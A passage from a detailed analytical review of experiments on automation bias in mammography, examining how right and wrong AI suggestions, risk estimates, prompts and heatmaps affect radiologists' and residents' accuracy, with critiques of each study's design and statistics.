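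The same percentages also make the beginners' trust in the program look more reasonable. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms after the opening set, or 70%. If accuracy with right advice was the same on those 40 as overall, inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of them, moderately experienced readers on 64% and very experienced readers on 71%. The first two groups would then have done better by copying. Following the program was sensible for a beginner who would be right about half the time alone, even though it was wrong in 30% of cases and she could not tell which ones.

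### Harder cases and milder mistakes

The readers saw right and wrong advice on different mammograms. Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity because it compares each reader with herself, but that comparison only removes differences between readers. If the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder to categorise than the others, some of the fall in accuracy would have happened anyway. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the 12 cases would have had to be so hard that beginners were right only a fifth of the time. Still, the experiment cannot measure how much difficulty contributed.

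The clinical meaning of the errors is also uncertain. The headline percentages count a harmless swap of category 4 for 5 the same as dismissing a suspicious finding, so they don't measure how many cancers readers missed or how many healthy women they would have recalled. In particular, they don't show that wrong advice makes beginners miss 80% of cancers.

The rate of wrong advice, 12 in 40, is far higher than in software that clinics use, as Sánchez points out, and no patient depended on the answers. He therefore classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. It isn't clear whether these features made the effect larger or smaller. Readers who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious, so each error might be more persuasive if errors were rarer. On the other hand, radiologists may take more care when deciding about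 a real patient, and the run of ten correct suggestions was meant to build trust quickly. Total harm depends on how often the software is wrong. If a real system gave wrong categories in 3% of examinations and readers followed the same share of them, a tenth as many errors would result.

### The researchers' reply and Baltzer's editorial

Dratsch and colleagues presented the result as evidence that any radiologist can be subject to automation bias. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, had expected less experienced readers to be influenced and was surprised that very experienced ones were too. The researchers worry that radiologists who come to trust AI may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them," as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

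Readers in every group rejected about one correct suggestion in five, so they were not simply copying, and "mindlessly" is too strong a word. They seem to have weighed each suggestion against their own impression and given the suggestion too much weight when it was wrong.

Besides the missing unaided reading, the researchers acknowledged that they had not considered other factors that might have affected the ratings and had used only mammograms with standard BI-RADS ratings. Dratsch told Fischer (2023), in *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology*, that the team wanted to use eye tracking to compare radiologists working with and without AI. This would help to show whether a suggestion changes where radiologists look. The team would also need the unaided ratings to measure the harm to radiologists' decisions.

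Dratsch proposed several safeguards. The software could display its estimated probability for each category, its makers could teach users how it reaches its results, and hospitals could make sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions.

Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote the accompanying editorial, *Automation Bias in Breast AI*. He saw the experiment as a reason to be cautious about introducing AI without proper training and knowledge of its reliability. AuntMinnie lists his four recommendations: continuous training, regular measurement of radiologists' performance with feedback, transparent and validated algorithms, and background triage by AI that would show a result only when it was likely to help.

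Training and feedback are meant to help radiologists resist wrong advice, whereas the background system gives them less advice to resist because it gives none on most examinations. It would not completely solve the problem, since readers might take the absence of advice as reassurance, as some users of CAD did with missing prompts. Warnings may not be enough either, since Skitka's students relied too heavily on an aid they knew was imperfect.

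The experiment with 12 wrong categories tested none of these measures. A related experiment with 15 mammograms, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, did vary the explanations given with the advice and what participants heard about AI beforehand.

In *Help or Hindrance?*, Orenstein interviewed Constance Lehman, a professor of radiology at Harvard Medical School, about the experiment. Lehman was not surprised that studies of AI in mammography disagree, and thought people should judge each one in light of its design and methods. She considered experiments on bias as important as the large Swedish screening trial, because many practices were already replacing their old CAD tools with AI.

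### Misleading risk estimates for residents

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment that deals with the problem of unequal cases. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) judged 15 breast cases. Ten were early-stage residents in their first three years of training, and ten were advanced residents in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a dedicated rotation in breast radiology.

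The cases were fictional and contained no images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, wrote each one as a radiology report with the patient's history and a description of the mammography or ultrasound findings. Two radiologists, with 23 and four years of experience in breast imaging, checked and edited the reports and agreed on the correct answers. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant.

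Each case included a line giving the "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a short interpretation. The researchers prepared two versions of every case, one with an estimate that agreed with the experts and one in which they deliberately moved the estimate into a different risk band, by between 33 and 80 percentage points. A malignant case might be given a low or intermediate risk, for example. Because the errors were planted, as in the earlier experiment, they don't show how often a language model would make such mistakes by itself.

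The researchers made two survey forms with the same cases, but each form showed the opposite version of every case from the other. They assigned residents to the forms at random, so no resident saw a case twice and comparable readers saw both versions. Differences in difficulty between cases therefore can't explain the effect of the estimates.

Residents gave each case a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5 and chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging and biopsy. The researchers scored categories 1 and 2 as one group and 4 and 5 as another, so that nearly every category error they counted was one that mattered for the patient. They scored the management decision separately.

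| Group and decision | Correct with agreeing estimate | Correct with misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage: BI-RADS | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage: management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced: BI-RADS | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced: management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| All residents: BI-RADS | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All residents: management | 84.0% | 67.3% |

Early-stage residents did much worse when the estimate was misleading, while advanced residents did about as well as before. However, the advanced group gave only 75 answers on each side of the comparison, so its results are compatible with a fall in management accuracy of up to 11 points. Among all residents, the fall in accuracy was statistically significant for management but not for BI-RADS category (p = 0.060).

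Correct management decisions fell most among early-stage residents on malignant cases, from 23 of 25 when the estimate agreed with the experts to 12 of 25 when it was misleading. Advanced residents' correct decisions on these cases rose from 22 to 24, probably by chance. On benign cases, where the misleading estimate was too high, early-stage residents' correct decisions fell from 19 of 25 to 12. That fall was not significant, but it was not much smaller than the fall on malignant cases, and the researchers found no reliable difference between types of case in how often residents followed wrong estimates. They suggest that fear of missing a cancer may lead beginners to accept a high estimate even when the findings look benign.

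### A gap in skill

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues accept that part of the early-stage residents' poor performance on malignant cases may reflect a gap in skill unrelated to AI. Even with an agreeing estimate, these residents put only 11 of 25 malignant cases in category 4 or 5, and they did poorly at this task whatever the estimate was.

The same residents chose the right management for those cases 92% of the time. It is odd to grade a case below "suspicious" and then manage it correctly as a cancer. They may have taken the decision from the estimate and its interpretation. If so, they might have managed far fewer than 92% of the malignant cases correctly without an estimate, and the fall to 48% would partly reflect losing help they had relied on. This experiment also had no unaided readings, so how much of the fall this explains is unknown.

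The skill gap also affects the study's main statistical result. Adjusted for case type, the odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents. But the researchers counted any answer that matched the wrong estimate as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without the AI. Early-stage residents make more mistakes, so the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in how readily the two groups followed the AI.

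Early-stage and advanced residents may still have differed in how often they adopted the estimate. A lack of skill would lower early-stage residents' scores with both kinds of estimate, but their management accuracy was 32 points lower with the misleading one than with the other. By the crude model above, they adopted the estimate in about a third of their management decisions, while advanced residents adopted it in about 1%.

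The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that residents kept their independence when choosing a BI-RADS category but gave it up when deciding on management. They report that residents who chose the right category under a misleading estimate still followed the AI on management 19.4% of the time, while a wrong category with the right management occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's totals. Of the 150 answers with a misleading estimate, 93 had the right category and 101 the right management, so eight more answers must have had only the management right than had only the category right. If 18 of the 93 had the wrong management (19.4%), then 26 of the 150 had the wrong category and the right management, which is 17%.

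### Why the advanced residents held firm

The results of the two experiments differ most for readers with intermediate experience. In the 2023 experiment, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists, who had worked in radiology for an average of 5.4 years, by 56 percentage points. It hardly lowered the accuracy of the advanced residents in the other experiment, who were in their fourth or fifth year. Years of training can't explain this gap, which probably comes from differences in the wrong suggestions and the tasks that the researchers gave participants.

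| | Dratsch and colleagues | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 50 mammograms | 15 written reports of fictional cases |
| Planted advice | A BI-RADS category, with a heatmap | A percentage risk, with an interpretation |
| Wrong advice | 12 of 40, after 10 correct suggestions | Half of all estimates |
| Readers | 27 radiologists in three groups | 20 residents in two groups |
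| Correct answer | The right BI-RADS category | The right group of categories; separately, the right management |
| Same cases with right and wrong advice | No | Yes |
| Unaided reading | No | No |

People working from the written reports didn't have to do the hardest part of the work, which is finding a mass and judging its features. A resident who reads that a mass is spiculated only needs to know what the word implies to see at once that a low risk estimate is wrong. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no such description to check the estimate against, and a confident suggestion may change what she thinks she is seeing. The researchers warn against applying their findings to AI that marks or scores images.

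The misleading estimates were also easier to distrust, because half of all the estimates were wrong, many by a wide margin, and residents did not see a run of correct ones first. Residents rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave the agreeing estimates a median of 5 and the misleading ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents, whose medians were 4 and 3, could hardly tell the two apart, and this affected their decisions. Residents also filled in the forms online without supervision, so some may have taken their time or looked things up.

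Radiologists and residents were also scored differently. A radiologist in the 2023 experiment who accepted a suggestion of 5 for a category 4 lesion lost a point, while a resident who did the same would have kept it. Some of the more experienced radiologists' apparent errors may have been harmless shifts like this.

Senior readers seem more vulnerable to wrong advice with images than with written reports. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment in which the most experienced readers still showed automation bias in 30.0% of the cases with manipulated advice, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced.

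## Reader studies with commercial AI and its own errors

Researchers can avoid relying on invented mistakes by selecting cases that a commercial product gets wrong and having readers judge them with and without its advice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from the company Lunit, which outlines suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. Readers saw outlines only around areas that scored 10 or more. An eye tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds.

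The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false prompts on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, so the typical reader recalled five or six of the 14 women instead of ten. On the healthy cases with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared five or six women instead of three.

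Both changes were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.002 for sensitivity and 0.004 for specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers used a test that ranks each reader's change between the rounds. With ten readers, the lowest p-value the exact version of this test can give is 0.002, which requires all ten to change in the same direction. So every reader probably found fewer of these cancers with the software. But the test treats the 14 cancers as fixed, and a different 14 might have given a noticeably different figure.

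### Why the false prompts did little harm

Even without the software, readers recalled about 79% of the healthy women in the false-positive group. Many of the images that the software wrongly flagged evidently looked suspicious to readers too, so its prompts could cause few additional false recalls.

The scores may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the software displayed three prompts, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it. The prompts make this false-positive advice, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 to mean that cancer was unlikely. In a Swedish study with Lunit's software, the researchers counted an examination as positive only if it scored at least 40, the level at which the software's specificity matched that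 of an average screening radiologist. By that standard, the advice on this mammogram was correct. The example doesn't show how readers would respond to a false prompt with a score of 90.

Practice is another possible explanation. Everyone read the cases unaided first, so by the second round they had already seen each image and may have become more reluctant to recall so many women. They recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, as they would if they had become more cautious. Under the signal-detection model applied earlier to the 2004 British experiment, enough extra caution to raise specificity from 21% to 39% would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, which would account for about 20 of the 32 points lost. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two small groups of cases. The software may also have caused the caution itself.

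*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that the radiologists handled false prompts well and that their scepticism was reasonably well calibrated. This is generous, because they still recalled about 61% of the healthy women in this group. The result also doesn't show that experienced readers are immune to false alarms, since even the most experienced group in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment leaned towards categories that were too high. However, a suggested category of 5 is a much stronger warning than an outline with a score of 35.

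### A shift towards the software's threshold

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift in a much larger set of cases, using mammograms of 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, double-read the mammograms with consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it. In the second session they saw the software's prompts, scores and overall verdict of positive or negative.

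The researchers also had the decisions other radiologists made when the women were originally screened. The table gives results after the consensus discussion, except those for the software, which involved no discussion.

| Who read the 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 232 | 6 |
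| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 307 | 124 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 284 | 53 |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% | 261 | 15 |

The study radiologists recalled far more women than the original radiologists had, both with and without cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence of cancer in the set, where half the women had it. Nobody told the study radiologists this, but the researchers think they gradually noticed and unconsciously became more willing to recall women. That is plausible, but the original radiologists also knew about past biopsies and reported symptoms, while the study radiologists had neither this information nor earlier mammograms, which help to rule out harmless findings. The study radiologists' recalls also had no consequences for real patients. These differences make it impossible to tell from the comparison how much of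 the increase in recalls is due to prevalence.

With AI, the radiologists' results moved towards those of the software. They missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The individual readings before consensus changed almost entirely from positive to negative, whereas inconsistency alone would have produced changes in both directions. The first reader (a role that two radiologists shared) changed 66 of 321 positive readings to negative and only two readings from negative to positive. The second reader changed 102 of 251 positive readings to negative and only four the other way.

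The first reader changed 25 readings to negative for women who had cancer, and the second reader changed 32. Nearly all of the reversals in deference to the software, right or wrong, were on doubtful cases, in which a reader has most reason to want a second opinion. The radiologists had graded suspicion from 1 to 5, and 161 of the 168 readings they reversed had a grade of 3. The first reader reversed 29% of positive readings that involved an architectural distortion and 23% of those with an asymmetry, but only 8% of those with calcifications. Where the mammogram showed three or more signs of cancer, this reader reversed only four of 58.

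This may have been harm, or just a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, readers drift towards the software's balance, making one type of error more common and the other less common. In the second, relying on wrong advice leads to more errors of every type. They suggest that a programme could deliberately use the first kind, for example to find more cancers among women at high risk.

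Their own results mostly fit the first kind, with some improvement in judgement. Under the signal-detection model, caution alone would have lowered sensitivity to about 60% at 86% specificity, but the radiologists' sensitivity was 75%. They missed more cancers with the software but became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. This is possible because the software was correct for 82% of the women in this set. The British experiment compared false negatives with false positives only in cases where the software was wrong.

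The Swedish figures also allow a rough check on the size of the British effect. At its threshold of 40, the software failed to flag 118 cancers. If all 39 newly missed cancers were among these, they made up 33% of the cancers the software did not flag. This is close to the 32 points in the British experiment, but it is an upper limit because the software may have flagged some of the 39.

### Reading order and the mix of cases

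In both experiments, everyone read without the software first, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed in the following six weeks. In Sweden, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds, and practice may account for part of this. Memory of the images can't easily explain why readers found fewer cancers the second time, but a decision to recall fewer women could. The researchers could have separated these effects by having half of the readers start with the software.

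Cancers made up half of the Swedish set and two-thirds of the British one, far more than in screening. A newer study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, argues that such enrichment distorts absolute error rates, but that comparisons between ways of reading remain valid if the way each reader reads each case is assigned at random. Studies in which everyone reads unaided first do not meet this condition.

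The British experiment may overstate the harm because its test set was enriched with cancers. If readers recall more readily when they expect many cancers, they would probably find fewer than 71% of these hard cancers unaided in ordinary screening. They would then have fewer correct recalls to lose through wrong advice, so the 32-point fall is a poor prediction of the effect in practice. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the Seattle experiment with CAD also found harm on unmarked cancers.

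### What the eye tracker recorded

When people study an image, their eyes jump around it and take in detail mostly during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. The fixation rate is the number of fixations per second, and the fixation duration is how long each one lasts. A lower rate or shorter fixations may mean a less thorough inspection, but neither measure shows where the person was looking.

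For cancers that the software missed, the fixation rate fell from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it. For healthy cases with false prompts, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter pauses to the missed cancers, apparently by mistake. The researchers' conference abstract links the shorter pauses to false positives, and their article in *Radiology*, as Hall quotes it, describes "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts".

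Filippo Pesapane makes a stronger claim in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. He writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the fall in sensitivity, because readers looked less often and for less time at the cases with cancer. This explanation relies on the same misplaced figure and attributes a large effect to a very small change. Over a 30-second reading, a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 13 fixations instead of 14. That is a drop of 6%, but the share of these cancers that the typical reader found fell by almost half.

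A small average change could still matter if the lost fixation would have landed on the tumour. Checking this would require knowing where readers looked in the cases they got wrong. Gaze researchers usually divide missed cancers into search errors (the eyes never reach the tumour), recognition errors (they pass over it too briefly) and decision errors (the reader looks at it for some time and still dismisses it). A fixation rate for the whole case doesn't distinguish between these errors.

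The lower fixation rate may also be a result of the readers' decisions rather than their cause. Readers tend to look again at something they intend to report. If they dismissed a lesion because the software had not marked it, they had less reason to return to it.

In the false-positive cases, readers looked for slightly less time at each pause but made better decisions, which also makes it harder to argue that less looking explains the harm. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it seems. AuntMinnie gives a p-value of 0.001 for the shorter pauses, which is lower than the test can produce from ten pairs of results. The researchers must have tested more observations, perhaps single readings, and repeated readings by the same ten people are not independent.

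The researchers report that readers' visual search changed only when the software's suggestions were false. This does support a role for the software, because if readers had just been growing used to the images, their search should have changed on the other cases too. However, only six of those other cases were healthy ones that the software had correctly left unmarked, so the most important comparison rests on few cases.

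Taib and colleagues infer that readers failed to detect the lesions because they put less effort into searching. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, but they fit the other mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues described at least as well, in which the reader sees something ambiguous and dismisses it because there is no prompt. The Swedish radiologists' reversals also suggest dismissal, since the radiologists had previously noted a suspicious finding in these cases.

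### A narrower search with better results

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a Dutch-led team, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, also used eye tracking and found that AI support helped. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions, with between four and 32 years of experience, read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, another commercial product. Half of the women had cancer.

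| Measure | Unaided | With AI support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

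The area under the curve is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen case with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The radiologists clearly became better at ranking cases by suspicion. Their recall decisions also seem to have improved, but not by enough to rule out chance.

With AI, the radiologists spent a second longer on the lesions and looked directly at less of the rest of the breast. The researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), acknowledge that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI but consider the search more efficient. Even without AI, direct fixations covered only about a ninth of the breast. Radiologists take in much of an image without looking straight at each part, so lower coverage does not necessarily mean they overlooked more.

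With AI support, the radiologists did not look at the lesions any sooner. The benefit seems to have come from what they did after their eyes reached them. Jessie Gommers, the joint first author, said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that high scores prompted a second, closer look, while low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. One healthy woman whom seven of the 12 radiologists recalled without AI had a low score. *Sharper screening: AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports a tendency towards higher sensitivity in cases the software rated very high risk and higher specificity in those it rated low risk.

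The same behaviour can explain the harm in the British experiment. A reader who gives more attention to marked areas and more weight to high scores will do better when the software is right, but she is more likely to miss a tumour that lies outside the marked areas or has a low score. The two experiments differ mainly in how often readers faced such cases. Taib and colleagues deliberately made almost a quarter of their set missed cancers and reported the results on those cases separately, whereas the main results from Gommers and colleagues are averages over all their cases.

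An average gain could even conceal an effect as large as the British one. Suppose that the software in the Dutch-led experiment missed 10% of the cancers (an invented figure), and that the radiologists' sensitivity on those fell by 32 points. To produce the overall gain of 5.5 points, their sensitivity on the other 90% would have to rise by g points, where:

0.9 × g − 0.1 × 32 = 5.5

This gives a g of about 9.7 points. A rise that large is possible because the radiologists missed 18% of all cancers without AI. So the average doesn't show that they resisted wrong advice, nor does the 32-point fall show that AI support makes radiologists worse overall.

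Gommers and colleagues raised the concern that AI marks could direct radiologists' eyes and lead to automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers considered the risk of erroneous advice relatively low because several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists. That accuracy is a good reason to expect a benefit on average, but it does little to protect a woman whose cancer the software misses. In Sweden, Lunit's software missed the cancer in nearly a third of the women who had it when the threshold was 40.

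AI doesn't always narrow a radiologist's visual search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot experiment with chest X-rays, found that radiologists who were shown boxes around suspicious areas located lesions sooner and looked at them for longer. They also covered more of the lungs and took more time overall. The effect of software on a reader's gaze probably depends on the task and the display.

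### Thresholds and local checks

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their thresholds to minimise false negatives, since readers may dismiss false positives. They also caution against increasing the number of prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

These two aims conflict because lowering the threshold makes the same software mark more areas. Only a more accurate program could miss fewer cancers without adding prompts. The display threshold in the experiment was already 10 out of 100, and the software still failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The reading times are also weak evidence against extra prompts, since mammograms on which software marks many areas may take longer to read anyway. The assumption that readers can safely dismiss false prompts is based on 14 healthy cases, most of which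 the readers were already recalling without help.

In an editorial on the experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may not notice when its performance changes after an update to the program or the mammography machine. According to Hall, she proposed that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own population. She also asked for particular care in training residents.

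Such tests would show how often the software is wrong, but not how often radiologists catch its errors. In a second editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital argue that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, including the people who use the software, in a range of clinics and as radiologists gain experience with it. The British readers had little previous experience of AI support, so they may not have learned which kinds of cancer it tends to miss.

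RSNA reports that Gommers and her colleagues are pursuing a different remedy, with further experiments on whether radiologists should see the advice as soon as they open a case or only on request. They are also developing ways to predict when the software's output is uncertain, which would allow the kind of selective advice that Baltzer recommended.

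## Experiments on how the advice is presented

Developers can't remove every software error, but they can choose when readers see each suggestion and what appears beside it. Researchers have tried adding heatmaps, delaying the advice until the reader has made a first decision, warning readers that the software makes mistakes, and showing no advice when the software's confidence is low. Some of these experiments tested radiologists on mammograms, but others used students or other kinds of medical cases.

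### Heatmaps beside a suggested category

The most encouraging result for heatmaps comes from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Between March and June 2024, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested six breast radiologists, two with little experience, two with a moderate amount and two with a lot. They published the results in *European Radiology* in 2026 as *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read without AI in the first session, with an AI-suggested BI-RADS-like category in the second, and with both a suggested category and a heatmap in the third.

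Half of the cases were malignant. In 30% of them, the researchers moved the AI's category by one step without telling the radiologists. They wanted the errors to be plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The suggestion appeared before the radiologist had decided in half of these altered cases, and after a first reading in the other half.

The heatmaps came from a method called Grad-CAM. Inside an image-recognition network, a mammogram becomes a stack of coarse grids, each with high values wherever a certain visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a category would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and the average over the whole grid becomes that grid's weight (w). The heat at any position is the weighted sum of the grid values there (A), with negative totals set to zero:

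heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …)

The program then stretches the result to the size of the mammogram and colours it. The map shows which areas of the image supported the network's output, but not how the network classified the finding or whether the output is correct.

Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the computer's wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own assessment. When they saw it afterward, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), an error the researchers call anchoring. In the session with heatmaps, the counts were 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%).

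| Experience | Wrong advice shown first | Wrong advice shown after a first reading | Wrong advice shown first, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2 readers) | 41.7% | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Medium (2 readers) | 36.7% | 35.0% | about 17% |
| High (2 readers) | 30.0% | 28.3% | about 17% |
| All (6 readers) | 36.1% | 33.9% | 17.8% |

The medium group's figures can be calculated from the totals because each pair of readers gave 60 readings of each kind. The least experienced pair improved most in absolute terms, by almost 22 percentage points.

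The researchers report that every group's improvement was significant at p < 0.01. The most experienced pair went from 18 errors to about 10, and a simple paired test would give p < 0.01 for that change only if nearly all the readings that changed had improved. Such a test also treats 60 readings by two people as independent. The overall fall in errors is much better supported than the fall in any one group, and AuntMinnieEurope notes that the results by experience need caution because there were only six readers.

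The researchers suggest that heatmaps failed to prevent the remaining errors because radiologists may misread the patterns, trust the AI's apparent confidence too much, or fall back on mental shortcuts under time pressure. They present the experiment as showing that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that its influence can change. It does not estimate how often this happens in screening, where software makes far fewer errors.

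### Other explanations for the improvement

Each radiologist used the heatmaps in the last session, after seeing every mammogram twice and receiving 60 wrong suggestions. They may have remembered some cases, or learned that the software was often off by one category. Every radiologist read every case under every condition (a "fully crossed" design), but this doesn't remove the effect of a fixed order. The British and Swedish experiments with commercial AI had the same weakness.

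As in the experiment with residents, the radiologists would have given some of the answers that matched the wrong advice even without seeing it. Unaided, they were wrong on 13.8% of the cases with unaltered advice. If they were wrong equally often on the altered cases, and half of these mistakes happened to match the shifted category, about 7 of the 36 points would be errors they would have made alone. The researchers had unaided readings of the same mammograms, so they could in principle subtract such errors case by case. This would lower the estimate of harm but make the relative improvement with heatmaps look larger, because the radiologists' own errors would probably be about equally common in both sessions.

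The published odds ratios are hard to reconcile with the counts. When the advice was shown first, the odds of following wrong advice were 65 to 115 without heatmaps and 32 to 148 with them, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.38. When the advice was shown after a first reading, the ratio was about 0.41. The published ratios, adjusted in a mixed-effects model, are 0.56 and 0.61. These are closer to 1, although a model that allows for differences between readers and cases normally moves an odds ratio further from 1.

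The published margins of error are also odd. For advice shown first, the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.71, but a simple calculation from the 360 readings gives 0.23 to 0.62, which is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale such models use. The model may have included readings with unaltered advice, or other variables that change the meaning of the ratio. If 0.56 is the better estimate, heatmaps lowered the error rate from 36% to about 24%, preventing a third of the errors rather than half.

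It is also unclear how a heatmap would have exposed these errors. OC Academy's *How Explainable AI Protects Radiologists from Costly Bias* (2026) attributes the benefit to radiologists being able to see when an algorithm is focusing on healthy tissue. That could work for some genuine mistakes. In Milan, however, the researchers changed the category after the software had analysed the image, so a heatmap may have highlighted the right lesion. A bright patch over a mass doesn't show whether the mass belongs in category 3 or 4.

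If the heatmap came from the software's original answer, it might have contradicted the altered category, for example by showing little heat beside a suggestion of "suspicious". Real errors would not come with this clue, because the heatmap would match the mistaken answer. The heatmaps may instead have worked simply by making radiologists look again.

The same article claims that heatmaps halved "diagnostic errors", but the experiment shows a halving only in agreement with wrong suggestions on altered cases. On cases with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so errors fell by a little over a quarter. Practice and the AI's correct advice may account for much of that drop. Some one-step shifts, such as from 4 to 5, would also not change the patient's care.

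### Ninety-two radiologists and no clear benefit

A larger experiment found no benefit from explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Mohammad Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned 92 radiologists to seven groups. Three of the groups differed in how much explanation they could see. One had only the AI's suggested categories, another could also open a heatmap, and the third had the heatmap and a bar chart showing how features such as a mass's shape and margin had supposedly influenced the suggestion.

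The other four groups had all of these explanations but differed in what they heard about AI beforehand. One group watched a video about its strengths, one about its weaknesses and one about both, and the fourth watched no video. The videos featured recognised experts in medical AI.

All the radiologists judged the same 15 mammograms, giving a category to each breast. The researchers made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one category and two were off by two categories. The radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors.

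As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the right and wrong suggestions concerned different images and no group read the cases unaided, so the 50-point gap does not measure harm. But the comparison between groups is fairer than the one in Milan, because random assignment meant that practice affected every group equally.

The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before looking at the suggested category. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such charts could help people who read them.

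A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to be abnormal. The heatmaps therefore showed an expert's opinion and did not explain an algorithm's output, because there was no algorithm. A good heatmap of this kind could help a reader find a lesion, but it would also make a wrong category shown beside it seem more credible.

The researchers may have found no difference partly because of how they measured error. They report an average error of 0.05 categories for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with more, but these averages are close to zero because answers that were too high cancelled out answers that were too low. If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, they could easily have missed a benefit. With four suggestions too high and four too low, a heatmap that halved the influence of wrong advice would leave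 the average almost unchanged.

The groups were also small. Seven equal groups would have about 13 radiologists each, and each group would judge about 105 breasts with wrong suggestions. The difference between two such groups would have to be at least 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, or more if some radiologists were much more easily swayed than others. A comparison of correct answers would probably have detected an improvement as large as the one in Milan, but might have missed a modest one.

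The setting and the participants' experience may also have affected the results. The radiologists worked online on their own screens, more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. They were probably less able to judge the computer's suggestions than breast specialists at a cancer institute.

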